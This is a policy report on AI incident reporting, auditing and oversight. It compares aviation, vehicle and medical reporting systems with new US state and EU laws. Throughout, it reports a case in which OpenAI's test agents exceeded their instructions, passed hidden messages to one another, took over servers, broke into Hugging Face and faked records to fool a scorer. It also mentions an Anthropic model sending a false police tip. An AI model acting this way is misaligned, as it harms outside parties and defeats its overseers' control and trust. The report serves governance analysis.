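The decision of June 27 does not clearly fit any of Ezell and colleagues' three groups. They based their method partly on an aviation scheme that has separate levels for unsafe supervision and organisational influence, and the decision would fit under either. Anyone using their method on a company's internal tests should probably add a fourth group for decisions by management and staff. Otherwise, investigators could explain the agents' behaviour in detail but overlook the people who let the test continue.

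OpenAI's report also has gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that it omits the exact instructions the agents received. It also contains no computer code, whereas Hugging Face's July report included code and evidence from the company's own systems. Wijk and colleagues partly fill the first gap by reporting that the agents were told to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

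### Was the inquiry independent enough?

Under the agreement, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report. The investigators could always describe the scope and terms of their work, and they stated on the first page that OpenAI had not removed anything important without an explanation in the text. OpenAI did remove some details of how it had trained and used the research model. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators paraphrased the rest.

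Critics argue that such an inquiry is not independent. OpenAI set the period, could veto questions, could edit the result and could decline to invite the same investigators next time. The investigators acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from letting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Critics also object that the inquiry left out the takeover of OpenAI's own systems, which may have been the more alarming event.

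The inquiry was also much narrower than the one METR had proposed in July. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. The August team got interviews and transcripts, but could not run the models, search the training data or retrain a model.

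METR had also said that a narrow inquiry could be worth doing first, because a full one might take weeks or months and the public needs basic facts sooner. This inquiry supplied them about six weeks after the break-in, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. It also corrected a widespread misunderstanding of the agents' motive, which outsiders could hardly have done without the transcripts. OpenAI did not have to invite the team back when the team asked for better data, and Platformer describes the whole arrangement as voluntary.

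The quick inquiry was clearly better than relying on OpenAI alone, but the critics are right that its terms were suitable only for a first look. Its findings about the agents between July 8 and July 13 are fairly trustworthy. It gives no grounds for trusting OpenAI's training, safeguards or management, because the investigators did not examine them. A second inquiry into those subjects would need broader access and an investigator whose future work does not depend on the company's goodwill.

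### How long everyone had to wait

Three delays help show how well a company handles an incident: how long it takes to detect the event, to tell those affected, and to tell the public. OpenAI's case includes three separate events for which these delays can be measured.

| Event | Until OpenAI detected it | Until OpenAI told the outside company | Until OpenAI told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training start leaving messages for one another (May 12) | About 14 days | No outside company directly affected | 85 days |
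| Agents gain administrator control of the shared server (June 26) | 9 days | 10 days | At most 40 days |
| Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers (July 11) | 9 days | 9 days | 10 days |

The outside company in the second row is JFrog, which makes the server software. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw the agents had used so that JFrog could protect its other customers.

The figures for detection depend on what counts as detection. A security tool raised an alert one day after the agents took control of the server, but OpenAI took another eight days to recognise how serious the problem was. One team noticed the message board in May, but the people responsible for security incidents did not grasp its importance until much later. In both cases someone at OpenAI had part of the information early, and the longer delay was in passing it to someone who understood it and could stop the test.

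Hugging Face did better, locking the agents out two days after they first ran commands on its servers and announcing the break-in on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected. OpenAI realised that its agents were the intruders only on July 20, after a separate alert about its own systems.

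Hugging Face also warned Modal, a cloud computing service, before OpenAI did. Starting on July 9, the agents took over a program that a Modal customer was running and used it as a base for the attack. Hugging Face contacted Modal on July 13, a week before OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in.

Of the three connected events, OpenAI was quickest to disclose the one that its victim had already announced. It didn't disclose the message board in training, which had no outside victim to report it, until a security conference on August 5. Three events at one company can't establish a general rule, but they fit the suggestion from incident databases that outsiders mostly learn of failures that someone outside the company has noticed.

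Evidence can also be lost during long delays. When OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, it cleared the earlier message board, and the outside investigators saw only one transcript from before then. Under a 30-day limit on storing logs, the records from mid-May would have been deleted before the break-in at Hugging Face started.

OpenAI has since required staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have helped on June 27 only if the company had ranked that day's alert among the most severe. The staff who investigated it had found the message board and still saw no need to stop the test.

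## What do other industries show about getting people to report?

OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026 that AI agents were leaving messages for one another, but the public didn't hear about it until August. Airlines, hospitals and carmakers have had similar problems for decades, because the people who see a failure first often have good reasons to keep quiet.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes any reporting system in terms of seven design choices.

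| Choice | Options | What the nine industries tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning from failures, or holding someone responsible | Seldom both in one system |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, staff, companies or outsiders; to a company, a government agency or a private database | Companies with a legal duty usually report to a regulator |
| Kind of incident | Safety, rights or security | Most systems don't take both safety and rights cases |
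| How far the danger went | A hazard, a hazard exposed to people, a near miss or actual harm | Duties mostly cover serious harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Near-miss reports are mostly voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential (a few trusted people know the name) or anonymous | Companies seldom report anonymously |
| What follows | Sharing with trusted bodies, publication, investigation or penalties | Agencies that don't regulate the industry rarely punish |

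The purpose of a reporting system largely determines its design. A pilot who expects a fine for admitting a mistake probably won't report it, so a system meant for learning has to limit punishment. Accountability requires names, evidence and penalties, so a government that wants both may have to run two systems.

Whether a reporting system accepts near misses determines how much evidence it collects. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1 percent did major harm. By another estimate, healthcare has up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, but if it is similar, a system that accepts only reports of harm would miss most of the evidence.

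### Aviation's confidential reports

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, and everyone on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly cleared the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

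The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, started a reporting programme in May 1975. Less than a year later it gave the job to NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with FAA money. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it handles a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved fills in a form online or sends it by post.
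2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can alert whoever is able to fix it, without identifying the reporter.
3. Analysts combine reports about the same event and choose which ones to study further. They may phone the reporter with questions.
4. They remove everything that identifies the reporter, send back the part of the form with the name on it as proof of filing, and destroy the original.
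5. The reports they have studied go into a public database.

Reporters need the proof of filing because it can save them from a penalty. If a pilot breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still find a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The pilot must have broken the rule unintentionally and had no other violation in the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a pilot isn't competent to fly.

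The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. NASA now puts the usual figure above 10,000, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. Pilots sent 69 percent of that month's reports, and NASA issued 36 alerts that month. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would repaint, enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather. NASA can't order such changes and relies on others to make them.

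NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented. It also doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. Like AI incident records, they are better at showing that a problem exists than at showing how common it is, and they describe how the problem looked from the cockpit.

By contrast, the NTSB studies a small number of accidents in depth, using flight recorders and other physical evidence, and publishes their causes along with safety recommendations. It can't compel anyone to follow the recommendations, which makes companies more willing to cooperate. In the TWA case, the NTSB found the earlier near miss only after the crash, whereas a shared reporting system might have warned the crew in time.

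NASA also runs a version for the railways, with much less success. Only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies took part, according to the nine-industry study, and some withdrew because they thought the program was ineffective. A trusted operator and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to get most companies to join. The FAA had involved the aviation industry early in designing the aviation version.

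### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021, the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has ordered named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on public roads. The order covers vehicles that drive themselves and driver-assistance systems that control steering and speed while a person supervises. A crash must be reported if the system was on at the time or within the 30 seconds before.

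NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out two deadlines:

- Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. For self-driving vehicles, this also applies if any vehicle has to be towed away.
- Companies have until the 15th of the next month to report a self-driving vehicle's less serious crashes that damage property. These count if the damage will probably exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the self-driving vehicle did the hitting.

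The time limit for reporting starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, even a news story it hasn't checked. This makes it harder for a company to delay a report by continuing to investigate.

The order produced far more information than NHTSA had before. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) notes that the agency investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021, then recorded 522 crashes from July 2021 to May 2023. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets investigations against reports, but the order very likely made some difference. Espeland (2026), of NHTSA, counted 1,493 crashes through June 2025 in which a self-driving system was on.

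The reports are still a poor basis for ranking companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately, while the maker of a less connected car may hear about a crash only if the owner complains. A company could therefore look more dangerous than others because it monitors its cars better.

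Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report crashes in which another vehicle hits a self-driving car and does little damage. NHTSA decided that such reports rarely led to an investigation. It also rejected requests to include near misses, because reporting them would add to the burden on companies, which it already estimates at 19,208 hours a year. Dropping the low-damage crashes makes 2025 harder to compare with 2024, and could account for part of the fall in driverless car crashes per mile that Mengesha and colleagues calculated.

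A company can also report on time but leave out the most important fact. On October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's report to NHTSA the next day left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, then admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

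Cruise left information out of its report to NHTSA despite its duty to report, but that duty made the omission punishable. The regulator would have had a weaker case if reporting had been voluntary. Regulators still need some way to discover what a report leaves out, such as the vehicle's video or another person's account.

Companies can exploit badly written rules as well. Some American states required companies to report data breaches unless the data was encrypted, so companies didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, according to research cited in the nine-industry study. The same research found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent, possibly because companies took more care.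 This is some of the better evidence that requiring companies to report harm can also reduce it.

### Reports about medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Manufacturers must report malfunctions of their medical devices, while doctors and patients can report problems through a programme called MedWatch. By one estimate, 90 percent of the reports in the FDA's central database come from device manufacturers that are required to file them.

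The remaining reports can still matter, because different people notice different incidents. In a study of an emergency department, staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers also found some.

A manufacturer can report only the problems it learns about, which is probably a bigger limitation for AI than for most devices. A nurse can see when an infusion pump stops. But if software for reading scans misses a small tumour, the radiologist may miss it too, and the patient may not get a diagnosis until a year later at another hospital. By then, nobody may think to ask what the software had shown.

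Reporting of hospital incidents other than device failures shows what happens without a common standard. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting missed incidents. States had also adopted a national list of serious events in different ways, so nobody could combine their figures into reliable national data.

### When a frank report becomes evidence

In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the police criticised the delay.

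A useful report on such a case would explain why nobody noticed for two months, what engineers knew and which safeguard failed. Other developers could then check whether they had the same weakness. But as Hoefer points out, the same details would help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor show what the company knew and when. A company's lawyers will therefore tend to favour a short, vague report, and they have stronger reasons to do so when the incident is more serious.

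Individuals and companies in other industries often give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as their main reasons for not reporting incidents. In one survey, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that expect a lawsuit may also keep fewer records, which leaves investigators with less evidence.

A safe harbour is meant to encourage reporting by promising that a report won't lead to certain penalties. Confidentiality makes it hard to connect a report to the person who filed it. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) offers both. Its analysts can still ask the reporter questions before they remove the name, which is difficult or impossible in a fully anonymous system.

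Both protections reduce accountability to the public. Once NASA has destroyed the original report, nobody can use it to find out who made the mistake or whether the same person has made it before. With certain exceptions, the FAA can't use the report to punish a violation either. This seems a good trade for a near miss, since nobody was hurt and the FAA would probably never have heard about it otherwise. The FAA's offer sensibly excludes accidents, because the families of people killed in a crash have a strong claim to know what happened.

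Confidentiality for companies is harder to justify. Under the vehicle order, a company can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. NHTSA still sees everything, but readers of the public file may learn that a crash happened without learning how. Manufacturers of other products have used court orders and confidential settlements to keep defects out of public view.

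Some of these losses are avoidable. A law could bar courts from using a voluntary report as evidence while leaving the underlying logs and emails available to anyone entitled to them. An injured person could then still prove a case, though without the company's own explanation. This would reassure the company less, because people might still learn from a frank report where to look.

### The case for combining three kinds of report

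Dixon and Frase, writing for the research centre CSET, want the United States to collect reports of AI incidents in three ways. Companies would have to report specified incidents, professionals and organisations could report others voluntarily, and the public, including journalists and watchdog groups, could report through a separate channel.

Each channel would cover a weakness in the others. Voluntary systems miss incidents people would rather hide, and mandatory systems miss whatever the law didn't anticipate, which could be a lot for a new technology. Members of the public may notice a new kind of harm first, but they rarely know what caused it. The proposal also includes a common set of categories, an independent investigation agency modelled partly on the NTSB, and automatic recording in AI systems, similar to a flight recorder.

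Aviation offers some support for using several reporting channels. One study estimated that 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's databases. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. By comparison, news-based databases probably capture only a small fraction of AI harms, although a bird strike is much easier to recognise than a biased algorithm.

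A government-run public channel would probably not receive most complaints. In a European Commission poll, 81 percent of consumers who had reported a faulty product had told the shop or service provider, 26 percent the manufacturer and 10 percent a government agency. AI companies therefore need their own forms for reporting harm and a way to pass on serious cases.

The main objection to broad reporting duties is that they would overwhelm the receiving office with trivial reports. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum (2026), whose members would have to do much of the reporting, argues that companies shouldn't have to formally report every anomaly or near miss, and prefers voluntary channels for these. It also warns that confusing information sharing with incident reporting can produce rules too broad to act on.

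The Forum has an obvious interest in narrow reporting duties, but NHTSA reached a similar conclusion about minor crashes after reading thousands of reports. ASRS shows that an office can handle a large volume of reports if it sorts them quickly and studies only some of them closely. But ASRS has experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics to sort them, and an AI office would have to find people who could recognise an important failure in medicine, banking or software. Dixon and Frase don't propose that companies report everything. They leave the list of mandatory incidents to later work, and the strength of the objection depends mostly on that list.

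Too many separate reporting requirements can also cause problems. By 2023, 22 US federal agencies had at least 45 requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates. A single point of contact for reports would help. The US Coast Guard runs one for oil spills, rail accidents and other emergencies, and passes each report to the right agency.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

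The FAA can encourage pilots to report by offering not to suspend their licences. People who build or use AI systems generally have no licence to lose, so a government would have to offer them something else, such as protection from dismissal. Unions also help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions.

Removing the name from a report hides a pilot among many thousands, but it would do much less to hide a frontier AI developer, because only a few companies could have been running, for example, a test with hundreds of advanced agents. Competition makes this worse, since a rival could learn something valuable from a detailed report. If the regulator tried to win the companies' trust by working as closely with them as the FAA does with airlines, it might become too friendly to regulate them well.

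Almost every report to ASRS is about flying, but the same general-purpose chatbot can give bad medical advice, invent a legal citation and help a scammer, and no single agency understands all three. Pesticides may be a closer comparison than aviation, because they can hurt both the worker who sprays them and the person who eats the crop. Farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres all send reports through local and state bodies to national ones. But a doctor can test a patient for pesticide poisoning, and there is no equivalent test for harm by an algorithm.

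Even a perfect safe harbour produces no report when harm is spread so thinly over many people that nobody witnesses an incident, as when hiring software slightly lowers the scores of older applicants. An audit is more likely to find such harm.

An AI company may replace a model before an analyst finishes reading about its failure, whereas the runway in Los Angeles was still there when the airport answered NASA's alert. The new model could have the same fault, because developers usually can't remove a tendency from a model as cleanly as they can patch a security hole. A report on a retired model is therefore still useful if it records the version, instructions and tools involved, so that someone can test whether the replacement fails in the same way.

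## What must now be reported and audited, and what is only promised?

Developers of the most powerful AI models must now report certain incidents to the authorities in California and the European Union. New York and Illinois will add similar duties on January 1, 2027. None of these laws yet requires these developers to hire an outside auditor, but Illinois will from 2028. Until then, such audits depend on private arrangements and on a promise that six companies made to the White House.

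### The duties to report

The table is current as of early December 2026. The California row is based on the text of the law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The New York and Illinois rows rely mainly on *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

| Law and start date | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
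|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 1, 2026 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers | Essentially the same | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | The state, which is setting up an AI office in its financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
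| Illinois SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers | Essentially the same | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | State emergency agency and attorney general; in urgent cases, a suitable authority | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
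| EU AI Act, Article 73, with high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach of rights | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The state laws define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those for later fine-tuning. California requires all of them to report, but SB 53 penalizes only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with a very capable model but few customers would therefore face no fine under SB 53 for failing to report.

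Accounts differ on when New York's 72-hour reporting period begins. The law firm Fisher Phillips says it starts when the company determines that an incident occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that a reasonable belief that one occurred is enough. Both describe the law as signed in December 2025, before the state amended it in March 2026. The difference could matter a great deal, because a company that hasn't understood an incident can argue that it hasn't yet determined that one occurred. OpenAI took eight days to understand how serious its agents' takeover of an internal server was.

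In Europe, the Article 73 duty was due to begin in August 2026, according to the law firm Hunton. The EU then passed a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, which delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, and until August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

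The Article 55 duty has more force. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, get access to models and order a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask for a model's withdrawal, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". Its enforcement unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, The Next Web reported.

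### What counts as a reportable incident

The three states use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident. It has four categories:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
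4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

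These definitions leave out some alarming events. If a foreign government stole a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until somebody got hurt. An earlier version of SB 53 was broader, but amendments limited some of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 53's whistleblower rules still use a slightly wider definition, under which model theft also counts if it leads to property damage.

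The EU's "serious incident" can be much smaller. As DLA Piper (2025) sets out, it is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

If a chatbot's advice led to one user's death, the European definition could apply, but the Californian one probably would not unless the developer had lost control of the model. Both definitions mostly require actual harm, and neither covers near misses as such.

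The reports can be very short. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether the company was using the model internally. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

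The European Commission published a longer template for Article 55 reports in November 2025. It has also made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. This may encourage companies to be a little franker, though it gives them less protection than American pilots get, because a company that reports could still be fined.

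### What the new audit laws require

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

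The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises without taking notes. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

These terms would fix some weaknesses of voluntary audits. An Illinois developer can't hide a bad report or limit the audit to one product likely to do well. But it still chooses and pays the auditor, the same arrangement that produced many false readings in Gujarat. According to Latham & Watkins, the state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive only a redacted copy, so they may learn no more than the public does.

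The audit also has a fairly modest purpose, which is to judge whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act. The Act mostly requires the company to write a safety framework, follow it and publish certain reports, so a developer with a vague framework could pass more easily than one that made ambitious promises. Brundage and colleagues warned about this problem.

California and Virginia have started with the auditors instead. The table sets their measures beside the Illinois audit and the federal government's voluntary requests.

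| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audit section | Law; audits begin January 1, 2028 | Requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year |
| California SB 813 | Reported as enacted in 2026; start date unconfirmed | Asks a state agency to convene groups that will write standards for auditors |
| California AB 1405 | Reported as enacted in 2026; start date unconfirmed | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering or conducting audits |
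| Virginia HB 797 | Reported as enacted in 2026; licensing would need another law | Tells a legislative commission to study licences for auditors and recommend a bill |
| White House accord | Voluntary; deadlines of December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 | Six companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and board oversight |
| Federal key practices | Voluntary; published October 2026 | Advise developers how to prevent, handle and report incidents |

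This section takes the status of the California and Virginia measures from the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published in October 2026. The coalition campaigns for such laws and testified at the California hearings. It expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

The Californian register could help a company that has never hired an AI auditor and can't tell a careful firm from a careless one. Its effect on independent research depends on what the state treats as an "AI audit". Under a broad reading, a university team that tests a public chatbot for racial bias could have to register.

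### What the federal government has asked for

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. The companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent board committee receive all the results.

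The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which a later White House statement lists as SpaceX. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

It also had no dates at first. Stan lists the ones the White House published in December. By December 31, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

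The pledge sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company could sign a contract on December 31, keep its promise and still have no completed audit a year later. The pledge also has no equivalent of the Illinois rules on financial interests or publication.

In October, the federal standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gives advice on what to do when AI agents misbehave. It is meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The document uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where almost everyone else writes "AI". Trump had ordered federal agencies to change the term on the day of the accord. The advice doesn't depend on whether the agents are smarter than people.

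It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or safeguards their operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agents to take those actions. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot would not count, because the attacker's email contained the instructions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face clearly would count, because OpenAI had told them to hack only certain programs, and only in a specified way.

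A control incident doesn't have to hurt anyone or reach another company's computers. This is the main difference from the state laws, so control incidents would include events that those laws miss, such as agents taking over one of OpenAI's own servers.

The agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. For example, engineers might discover that a group of agents had access to a password for the company's payment system, though none had used it. The OECD would call this a hazard.

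The ten practices cover an incident from preparation to reporting. Several read like a response to the events of July. Developers should restrict communication between agents to intended channels, use infrastructure only once where possible, and expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in its security. A shared server where agents could leave messages from one day to the next does not meet the first two recommendations. After an incident, the agencies want companies to work with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly, but all of this is voluntary.

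### How the rules handled the break-in at Hugging Face

California's law had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains how a lawyer could reach that conclusion. Three of the four categories require harm of a scale or kind that did not occur. That leaves the fourth, deception by a model, which has three parts.

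The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden anything. Snow also spoke before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings on August 26. This part looks considerably stronger now, because the findings showed that agents had faked some of their records. OpenAI could reply that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. But the scorer belonged to OpenAI, and it is hard to see why fooling a developer's software should never count as deceiving the developer.

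The second part excludes evaluations designed to provoke the behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this exclusion as covering the test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and the wording supports their reading. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills, and it did not require deceiving OpenAI or attacking an uninvolved company.

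The third part is the most difficult. The deception has to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and this incident injured nobody and did limited financial damage. But SB 53's list of dangerous behaviour includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and escape from a developer's control, and the agents did both. Whether that made 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage more likely is a matter of judgement.

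Snow's conclusion was therefore defensible, but not obviously right. Arnold and Llerena point out a deeper problem with this category. A company has to report only if it already knows whether a model deceived anyone and what that implies about future risk, but a state needs the report to find that out.

California would not have learned much from a report anyway, because a report has to contain so little. The Office of Emergency Services could have forwarded it to the legislature or the federal government, but the public would still have relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose.

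SB 53 may apply to the incident in other ways. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, which have to cover risks from models used inside the company. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state, normally every three months. If OpenAI broke its framework, it could face a penalty even though the law didn't require it to report the incident. Outsiders can't easily check whether it did break the framework. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

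California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also announced an investigation into the attack, Mission Local reported. The investigation could reveal much more evidence than the short report SB 53 requires.

### What OpenAI told Europe, and what happened next

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, but it is unclear whether it had to. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the attack arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident, since it caused no death, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no serious damage to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

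OpenAI could also object that Article 55 doesn't cover the model mainly responsible. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55 applies once a company has put a model on the market, and that this model was an internal one OpenAI had never released. The Act also exempts research. Read strictly, these provisions would leave out the models that deserve the most attention, because a company's newest models are often its most capable and have the fewest safeguards during testing.

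The AI Office has not accepted that reading so far. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, handed over documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the first such requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

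The Commission said in December that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Several news reports called this an investigation, but the Commission uses that word more narrowly. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people quoted by Bloomberg who said formal proceedings could open in December or January. They suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would avoid the argument about unreleased models. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act extends that far.

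The AI Office is also looking at an earlier event in May, when thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. The Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Outside researchers had discovered the takeover, which OpenAI's monitoring and the AI Office had both missed.

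Europe has gotten more from its law than California has, even though OpenAI could dispute that it owed a report in either place. This is mainly because the AI Office can ask follow-up questions and fine a company that doesn't answer properly, while California's Office of Emergency Services mostly has to wait for reports.

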